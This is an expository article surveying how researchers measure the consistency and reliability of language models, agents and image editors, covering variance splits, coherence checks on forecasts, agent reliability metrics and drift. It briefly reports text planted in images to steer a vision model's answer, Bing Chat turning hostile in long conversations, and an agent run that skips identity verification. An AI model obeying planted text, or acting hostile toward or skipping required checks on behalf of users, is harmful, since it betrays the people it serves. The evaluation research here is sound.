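*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the spread of a model's answers over ten random seeds and again over 30 versions of the prompt. Refusals need separate treatment in both cases. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers across the seeds, the paper treats the spread as undefined instead of zero, because otherwise a model that always refuses would look perfectly stable.

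### Dividing up the variance

With many questions, several wordings of each and repeated runs of each wording, a tester can split the total variance into three parts. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with q for the question, w for the wording and r for the run:

Var(Y) = Var_q(E[Y | q]) + E_q[Var_w(E[Y | q, w])] + E_{q,w}[Var_r(Y | q, w)]

The terms measure differences between questions, between wordings of the same question, and between repeated runs of the same wording. Suppose a test has two types of question in equal numbers, and the chance of a right answer depends on the wording as follows.

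| | Half of the wordings | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Harder questions | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Overall accuracy is 0.45, so the total variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The easier questions average 0.7 and the harder ones 0.2, which gives a variance between questions of 0.0625, or 25% of the total. The variance between wordings is 0.04 for the easier questions and 0.01 for the harder ones, an average of 0.025, or 10%. The remaining 0.16, or 65%, comes from repeated runs.

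A tester who runs each wording only once can't separate the variance caused by wording from the random variance between runs. With many wordings, that tester would attribute 75% of the variance to wording, when its real share is 10%.

Romanou and colleagues ran each wording of a prompt only once, so the share of variance they attribute to the prompt can include random variation between runs, and they call it an upper bound. This share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The bound should be fairly close to the true share where the model ran almost deterministically, which is likely for Claude because it ran at temperature zero.

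The next table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

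Picking the worst change in each group overstates the effect of a typical one. Claude lost 6.5 points when the researchers inserted runs of spaces, but only 0.2 when they put spaces around punctuation. The typo setting was also severe, with a 50% chance of altering each word. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer, which could partly explain why they caused only small losses.

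In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each model and scored the originality and number of the ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
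| Particular pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Repeated runs contributed eight times as much variance in the number of ideas as prompts did, so comparing two prompts with one run each would mostly measure chance. Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, and only four made minor changes to the basic prompt, so the share of variance in originality due to prompts does not measure the effect of harmless rewording. The shares also depend on which models and prompts a study includes.

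### Answers that have to fit together

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "the bridge opened before 1933" and 0.5 to "the bridge opened in 1933 or later". Exactly one of these claims is true, so, as with the bets on rain, anyone who buys a bet on each claim at those prices is sure to lose 0.2.

Other rules connect more than two questions. In the next table, A is "the bridge opened before 1933" and B is "the bridge carried trains from the start". Each row is a separate example of a violation.

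| Rule | Condition | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| Consequence | P(before 1933) ≤ P(before 1940) | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, but the model gives 0.2 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, but the model gives 0.9 + 0.3 |

A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer, but it does not identify which answer is wrong. Answers that pass the check can still be wrong. The fictional bridge opened in 1934, so a model that gave 0.95 to "before 1933" and 0.05 to "1933 or later" would be perfectly coherent but further from the truth.

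Researchers measure violations in different ways. For negation, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, which is 0.2 in the bridge case. Andrews and Sarkar limit the bettor's total stake to 1, which gives a guaranteed profit of 0.1. This profit equals the largest change to any one probability needed to make the set coherent, here by moving to 0.6 and 0.4.

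Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The bridge case scores 0.043, about four times the failure threshold of 0.01. The formula gives the same error a higher score when the values are near 0 and 1. For example, the pair 0.5 and 0.6 and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 both have totals that are 0.1 away from 1, but the first pair scores 0.010 and the second scores 0.057.

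### Consistency checks on forecasts

Such checks are useful for forecasts because nobody can mark the answers yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now old, about events after 2024. Besides negation and paraphrase, they tested whether quantities moved in a possible direction over time, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, and whether conditional probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). These are the shares of strong violations, with a score above 0.2:

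| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong, while the difference for negation must exceed 0.2. This may partly explain GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule.

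To check whether randomness caused the violations, Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test but asked the same question four times instead of paraphrasing it. Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. They also prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, which cut negation failures from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

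The same method works on systems that play games better than any person. The chess program Leela Chess Zero should give a position without pawns the same value when the board is rotated or mirrored. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its valuations differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten checks and compared consistency with accuracy on events that had already happened. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so a lower score is better. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the simplest check did not reliably indicate accuracy.

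Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Paleka and colleagues tested the link by adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more coherent. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its forecasts carry no information.

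A later test by Andrews and Sarkar covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each model estimated the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, answering each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, which is twice the violation in the bridge case. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91.

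GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five passes 95% of the time, so its remaining incoherence was mostly not random, and averaging the five answers improved coherence only modestly. A test that only repeated each question would have made the model look very stable. It was the least repeatable model in the earlier studies, but those compared longer outputs, whereas each answer here was a single number.

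Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a mention of morning coffee, made the same model less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence, up to tenfold, came from an expression of optimism and from "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt, instead of one at a time, removed nearly all the incoherence, probably because the model could then make the numbers add up.

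### Same answer, different internal state

An answer can stay the same while the model's internal state changes. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They altered each image in ways a person would find harmless, then recorded whether the chosen option changed and how far the model's hidden state moved.

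Their main measure of movement was cosine distance, which is zero when two hidden states point in the same direction. For comparison, they also measured the distance between each image and randomly chosen unrelated images. The next table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B on the SEED-Bench test, from four runs with 3,500 images each.

| Change to the image | Answers changed | Internal movement, relative to unrelated images |
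|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Shrinking by 10% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Text such as "Answer is B" | 19.2% | 77.7% |

At least one change altered the answer for 37.6% of the images. The added text names an option that the model did not choose, so it is not a neutral perturbation. Wani and colleagues treat it as an instruction hidden in the image. In the controls, random text changed 6.4% of answers and empty boxes changed 4.3%, so covering part of the picture explains only a small part of the effect.

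Rotating an image can also change the correct answer to a question about what is left or right of something. In a separate check on 100 images, blurring changed 8.0% of answers and image compression changed 7.4%, although neither moves any object. Changes in the correct answer therefore don't explain all of the instability.

The 77.7% is an average over all images with added text, including those where the answer changed. If the hidden state had moved only in those cases, it would have had to move about four times the distance between unrelated images, so much of the movement almost certainly occurred where the chosen option stayed the same. But the measure uses the hidden states of a freely worded answer, so part of the movement may reflect new wording. A cleaner measure, taken before the model starts to answer, still showed more movement for added text than for any other change.

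Not all models showed this much movement. In Gemma 3 4B, added text moved the hidden state by only 18% of the distance between unrelated images, yet it changed 20.3% of the answers, slightly more than in Qwen. The amount of internal movement is therefore a poor guide to which of two models will change its answers more often. Greater accuracy did not mean greater stability either. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than the 4B version (53% against 47%), but at least one change altered its answer for 67.1% of images, compared with 47.1% for the 4B version.

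Some shift in the model's internal state is expected when the image changes, and it is harmless if it doesn't affect the choice between options. Such a shift is a reason to test a stable answer under more changes, but it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. A shrinking margin, the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the runner-up, is a more direct warning. Even if the answer has stayed the same, a slightly larger change may flip it.

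## Measuring consistency across repeated agent runs

An agent is a model that finishes a task by taking many actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. Comparing only the final results of repeated runs can miss important differences. Suppose an airline's agent handles the same refund request three times.

| Run | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| A | verify identity, look up booking, check policy, pay refund, send receipt |
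| B | verify identity, check policy, look up booking, pay refund, send receipt |
| C | look up booking, check policy, pay refund, send receipt |

All three runs end with the same refund, but in run C the agent never verifies the customer's identity. Runs can also differ in cost or leave behind changes nobody asked for.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for agents. The consistency and robustness measures concern stability, while the rest cover stated confidence and safety.

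### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its score is

C_out = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over tasks.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 |

An agent that always fails scores as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues want a measure separate from accuracy because an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. The consistency score also ignores how a run fails.

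With few runs, the score is too high on average. If the true success rate is 0.5, five runs can't split evenly, so the score is never 0 and its expected value is 0.2. For K independent runs and a true consistency of C, the expected score is

E[score] = C + (1 − C) / K

A tester can correct an average over many tasks by computing (K × score − 1) / (K − 1), though the corrected value for a single task can be negative. An early preprint of the paper had a mistake in its calculation of outcome consistency, so the conference version is the one to follow.

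### Actions and costs

Rabanser and colleagues compare two runs by the mix of actions and by their order. They calculate the similarity of the mix as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the runs' distributions of action types. For order, they use 1 minus the normalised edit distance between the two action sequences, where each edit applies to a whole action rather than a character.

| Pair of runs | Similarity of mix | Similarity of order |
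|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The average scores are 0.93 for the mix of actions and 0.67 for their order. Under these formulas, the order score can never exceed the mix score, since two sequences can only line up where they contain the same actions. Both scores depend on how finely the tester divides actions into types. If "look up booking" and "check policy" both counted as "database query", runs A and B would be identical.

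In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) also separate outputs from the steps that lead to them. They measure the consistency of outputs with U-statistics, a family that includes averages over all pairs, and use kernels for the sequences of steps.

Resource consistency measures how much the cost of a task varies. For each resource, such as money, time or calls to tools, the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. The score is

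C_res = exp(−average CV)

In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls in one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls in another. If the standard deviation divides by the number of runs, the coefficient of variation is 0.96 for tokens and 0.88 for tool calls, and the score is 0.40. With only two runs, neither coefficient can exceed 1 under this formula, so the score cannot fall below 0.37, however much the runs differ in resource use. Rabanser and colleagues use only successful runs here, so that a run that fails early isn't mistaken for a success that used few resources.

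### Robustness ratios

The robustness measures divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

R = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

If accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, R is 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues compute R separately for faults such as timeouts, changes to the environment such as renamed data fields, and reworded instructions.

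Like overall accuracy, the ratio can hide changes in individual tasks that cancel each other out. The cap also removes chance gains but keeps chance losses, so the average falls slightly below 1 even if the change has no effect.

The fault test triggers a fault in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing code then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent receives an error in only about 2% of calls, which makes the test milder than the 20% fault rate suggests.

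Some rewordings may also make a task easier. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They ran each model five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models ran at their default settings, so their results may include more sampling variation.

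The results for GAIA, from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, cover these ranges:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of action mix | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Similarity of action order | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Resource consistency | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to environment changes | 0.91 | 1.00 |
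| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The least accurate and most accurate agents both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. For the most accurate agent, this means it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between about 17% and 25% of the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar types of action in each run but vary their order. The formulas guarantee the direction of the gap between consistency in action type and consistency in order, so only its size is informative. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

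Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* give more exact τ-bench scores. The accuracies correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, which implies that each task was run three times instead of the planned five. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results match and 1/9 if they don't, so the number of tasks with mixed results can be calculated from the average score.

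| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Always solved | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 1–3 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 12–13 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 18–19 | 2–3 |

GPT-5.5 solved at least 18 of the 26 tasks in every run, while Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three. Yet their outcome consistency differs by only 0.068, which is equivalent to two mixed tasks. Claude 3 Haiku has a slightly higher average robustness ratio than GPT-5.5 (0.98 against 0.97) because an agent that rarely succeeds has little accuracy to lose.

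The study's main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The scoring explains part of this. Older models got credit for consistency when they failed every time, and robustness to faults was already at least 0.95 for 14 of the 15 agents on GAIA, which left little room for improvement. But the best agents' mixed results across runs are still a problem for anyone who needs a task to succeed every time.

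### The chance that every run succeeds

The measure pass^k is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. An agent that fails every run scores high on outcome consistency but zero on pass^k. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

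The average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task has a pass^8 of 0.43, but one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^8 of 0.90. Testers therefore estimate it task by task. If c of n runs succeed on a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of [ C(c, k) / C(n, k) ]

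Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 0.2. Individual estimates are noisy, but their average is unbiased if the runs are independent.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs. A single run could therefore have ended in either success or failure on roughly 42% of the tasks.

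### Why computer-use agents fail on repeats

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes of inconsistency between runs: randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan. They ran each task three times and counted it as reliably solved only if all three runs succeeded.

Three smaller models were run at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference to remove randomness in the choice of tokens. The share of reliably solved tasks rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three still solved some tasks in only one or two runs, so some of the variation must have come from outside the model's token choices.

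The other tests used stronger models. The table shows the share of reliably solved tasks.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

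Clearer instructions helped all three models, though Kimi's gain in reliably solved tasks could be due to chance. The researchers wrote these instructions using the scripts that grade the tasks, so the gain reflects both clearer wording and information about the grading. The specific feedback given on retries also drew on the grading, and those runs had extra attempts. Retries that revealed only whether an attempt had failed helped less.

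The plans came from earlier runs that the researchers labelled as successes or failures using the true results. The plans helped GPT-5 most. Claude became less reliable with the first plan and regained most of the lost reliability with the second. A fixed plan can thus make an agent repeat a poor approach. A user without the true results might also extract worse plans.

To decide whether a change in reliability was real, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared the same tasks before and after it. If b tasks become reliably solved and c tasks stop being so, McNemar's test uses

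χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A net gain of 20 tasks is strong evidence if 30 improved and 10 got worse (χ² = 10), but weak if 110 improved and 90 got worse (χ² = 2).

### Consistency across different tasks

An agent can behave consistently when it repeats one task and still approach each new task differently. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) studied 9,191 runs of six coding agents. They trained a classifier to predict a run's success from 12 features, such as its length and share of file edits. They treated two runs as similar if the same features pushed the prediction in the same direction.

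GPT-4o solved 25% of its tasks and an agent based on Llama 405B solved 26%, but average similarity across tasks was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for the Llama agent. The Llama agent's attempts at the same task were more similar, at 0.35. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, without the classifier, the large gap disappeared and all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54. The open models also shared agent software, which may explain some of the difference. The result is a reason to measure consistency across tasks separately, but it is weak evidence about which agents behave more consistently.

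### Drift within a long task

An agent can also drift from its instructions or goal as it takes more steps. Comparing complete runs may not reveal this, since ten runs that drift in the same way look consistent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use "temporal coherence" to mean an agent's ability to keep its memory, context and intent logically consistent. This differs from coherence in the sense of compatibility between repeated outputs.

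Rabanser and colleagues give Microsoft's Bing Chat as an early example. In long conversations its persona changed, and it sometimes became hostile or told users it loved them. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

Drift would appear as a rising chance of failure per step. Longer runs can fail more often even without drift, because an agent with a constant 1% chance of breaking an instruction at each step has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 steps. Long runs also tend to involve harder tasks, so comparing early and late steps of the same runs is better than comparing short runs with long ones.

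Even within one run, a change in behaviour may be part of the work. A coding agent may read files at the start and run tests at the end while pursuing the same goal. To distinguish such changes from drift, a tester can give a fresh agent the same late subtask, with the same files and instructions but without the long history. If the fresh agent follows an instruction that the original agent breaks, the accumulated history is a likely cause. The agent's notes can also drift from the state of the files or database, so a tester can compare them at intervals.

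### Composite stability indices

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures into one score for systems in which several agents work together. The measures fall into four groups, and each is scaled so that 1 means perfect stability.

| Group | Weight | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.30 | Similarity of meaning, similarity of reasoning, accuracy of stated confidence |
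| Tools | 0.25 | Choice, order and settings of tools |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, efficiency of handovers, division of roles |
| Limits on behaviour | 0.20 | Output length, new types of error, human interventions |

Rath chose the weights and does not derive them from data on which changes cause harm. The index signals drift if it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The last group has a total weight of 0.20, split equally among three inputs. If the score for human interventions fell from 1 to 0 while every other score stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.93. Even if all three scores in the group fell to 0, the index would be 0.80, which is above the threshold.

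Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. Those figures reflect the simulation's assumptions, so they do not show how often real agents drift or how much damage drift does. Drifting systems also needed about three times as many human interventions, but interventions are part of the index, so some of that link comes from how the index is defined.

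The Princeton study's overall reliability score is also a composite, though it comes from real runs of the models. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight. On GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% accuracy both score 0.82. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because averaging could hide a rare but severe failure behind good results elsewhere. They advise users to look at the separate measures that matter for their application.

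### When different routes are acceptable

Repeated runs can take different routes if each one reaches the required end state, follows every rule along the way and stays within the limits on cost and side effects. A coding agent that adds validation to a login form can start with the visible form, the server or the tests. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) checks whether agents reach an equivalent end state under altered conditions, not whether their text is similar. τ-bench also checks the final contents of the database.

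Checking only the end state may miss a broken rule. The refund runs all leave the same payment in the database, but run C breaks a rule if the agent must verify a customer's identity before opening a booking. Similarity scores are a poor way to catch this, since run C has an order similarity of 0.80 with run A, while the harmless run B scores only 0.60. A safer test is to check directly that the agent verifies identity before looking up the booking in every run.

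Similar routes are still useful when an auditor has to review every run or staff need to be able to undo an agent's changes, because a familiar sequence of actions saves work. For open-ended or creative tasks, Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving route similarity out of the overall score, since an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked.

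## Measuring drift in images and in outputs fed back to the model

A vision-language model's answer can stay the same when its input image changes, and a tester can check this by comparing two words. When the output is an image, the comparison is harder because the tester has to choose what kind of difference counts, and that choice can reverse the result.

### Comparing two images

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixels at the same position. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, give these formulas for images x and y:

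MSE = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i − y_i)²

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

N is the number of pixel values. Within a patch, μ is the mean of each image, σ² is its variance, and σ_xy is the covariance between the two images. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images have an MSE of 0 and an SSIM of 1. Some studies convert MSE to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE) for pixel values between 0 and 1. PSNR falls by 10 dB when MSE increases tenfold.

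Both measures compare matching positions, so they can fail when an image shifts. Suppose one image consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, a second is the same pattern shifted by one pixel, and a third is plain mid-grey.

| Compared with the original stripes | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Plain grey | 0.25 | 0.00 |

By both measures, the blank picture is closer to the original than the shifted one is, although most people would call the shifted picture and the original identical. Stripes this fine are an extreme case. In a photograph, a one-pixel shift mainly affects edges and fine texture.

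Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which is a distance despite its name, passes both images through a trained network and compares the features in each layer l:

LPIPS = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(x)_hw − φ_l(y)_hw)‖²

φ_l(x)_hw is the list of features at position (h, w) in a layer of height H_l and width W_l, and w_l holds learned weights. LPIPS still compares position by position, but each feature covers a patch of the picture, so a small shift should usually matter less than it does for MSE.

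CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns a whole picture into one embedding. Shifting a picture slightly should barely change the cosine similarity between its embedding and another picture's, but this measure can also miss a change in a small detail, such as the number on a sign.

Sometimes only a specialised measure captures the property that matters. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested three methods for editing photographs of the retina. When the researchers chose settings for realism and editing success, human readers judged one method's edits to show a different eye more often than the same eye. Gentler settings preserved identity better, with little loss of realism or editing success.

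### The null-edit test

A null-edit test tells an image model to change nothing. The correct output is then the input itself, so any difference is drift.

*The Drift Kernel* applied this test to four older models, using 100 images, four noise strengths and six prompts. Three prompts were short, such as "Do nothing", and three demanded an exact copy. The models work on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. They add noise to it, remove the noise step by step, and pass the result to a decoder that produces the picture. The drift kernel of a model M is the expected squared deviation at noise strength σ:

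K_M(σ) = E[‖I′ − I₀‖² | σ] ≈ k_M σ² + c_M

I₀ is the original and I′ is the output. The quadratic form comes from treating the decoder D as nearly linear for small changes. If a latent μ has a random error ε with variance σ² in every direction, then D(μ + ε) ≈ D(μ) + Jε, where the matrix J gives how strongly each pixel responds to each part of the latent. The average of ‖Jε‖² is σ² Tr(JJᵀ), so k_M = Tr(JJᵀ), the sum of the squared entries of J. The constant c_M covers errors that do not depend on the noise. Doubling σ should therefore quadruple the drift above c_M.

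| Model | k, short prompts | c, short prompts | R², short prompts | k, exact-copy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.0345 | 0.0028 | 0.960 | 0.0346 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.0685 | 0.0016 | 0.979 | 0.0801 |
| SDXL | 0.0710 | 0.0024 | 0.964 | 0.0770 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.0023 | 0.0051 | 0.883 | −0.0010 |

For SDXL, the fit predicts a drift of 0.0052 at σ = 0.2 and 0.0138 at σ = 0.4. InstructPix2Pix drifts by about the same amount at every strength, so the quadratic form does not usefully describe its drift. Demanding an exact copy did not reduce k in the other three models, and k was 17% higher in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

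*The Drift Kernel* reports an R² of 0.97 for the combined fit, where 1 would be perfect. This does little to distinguish a quadratic law from a linear one, because over the four strengths tested (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), a perfectly straight line in σ would also fit the quadratic form with an R² of 0.97. The published LPIPS averages for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL fit a straight line slightly better than a quadratic (R² of 0.98 against 0.94). All the runs used a single seed. The data show clearly that drift rises with noise strength in three of the models, but more strengths would be needed to establish the shape of the curve.

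The test also showed that pixel error can stay low even when an image has visibly degraded. Aerial photographs had the lowest average MSE, 0.0022, compared with 0.0124 for artworks, yet some had blurred into shapeless patches. Their error stayed low because they had little texture to lose.

### The same noise in separately trained models

Another kind of test holds the starting noise fixed and changes the model. In *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn noise into a picture by following learned velocities, with no further random draws. They gave pairs of separately trained models the same noise and compared the resulting faces using ArcFace, a face-recognition network. Each average in the main comparisons covers 4,000 pairs of faces.

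Unrelated pairs of faces had an average similarity of 0.37 rather than 0 because the pictures all show faces, so a raw score s is hard to interpret without this baseline. One way to adjust for it is to compute (s − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), which, like kappa, gives 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

| Difference between the two models | Similarity s | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| One trained on half of the data | 0.79–0.83 | 0.67–0.73 |
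| Only the training seed | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| About 20 times as many parameters | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Trained on halves with no image in common | 0.72–0.74 | 0.56–0.59 |
| A different type of network | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| A retrained encoder and decoder | 0.32 | −0.08 |

Removing half of the training data changed the faces about as much as retraining with a new seed did. Retraining the encoder and decoder removed the resemblance altogether. Two unrelated faces score slightly higher than 0.32, so without that baseline, someone might mistake 0.32 for a weak likeness.

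Briq and colleagues attribute the stability to the formula for the ideal velocities on a finite set of images, in which a few training images dominate each path. When they followed that formula after removing up to 90% of the images at random, fewer than 3% of the paths whose original destination was still in the set changed destination. Removing a whole group had more effect. A model trained without the pictures classified as female matched the full model at only 0.58.

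High similarity did not guarantee good pictures. Two ways of selecting half of the data produced faces with visible flaws and much worse quality scores, yet their similarity to the full model's faces was still 0.80. The baseline of 0.37 also applies to only one dataset and one measure. It is not comparable with the similarity of 0.71 to 0.74 on ImageNet, a collection of varied photographs, because that was calculated with a different embedding.

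### Feeding each output back in

Small changes can build up when each output becomes the next input, as happens when someone refines a picture over several requests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, repeated null edits for ten rounds on 120 pictures, using newer editors. These are the averages over their six groups of pictures, always measured against the original:

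| Editor | Average pixel change | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| SD3-UE | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

Seedream and Qwen have nearly the same SSIM, but Qwen's LPIPS is much higher, so the gap between them depends on the measure.

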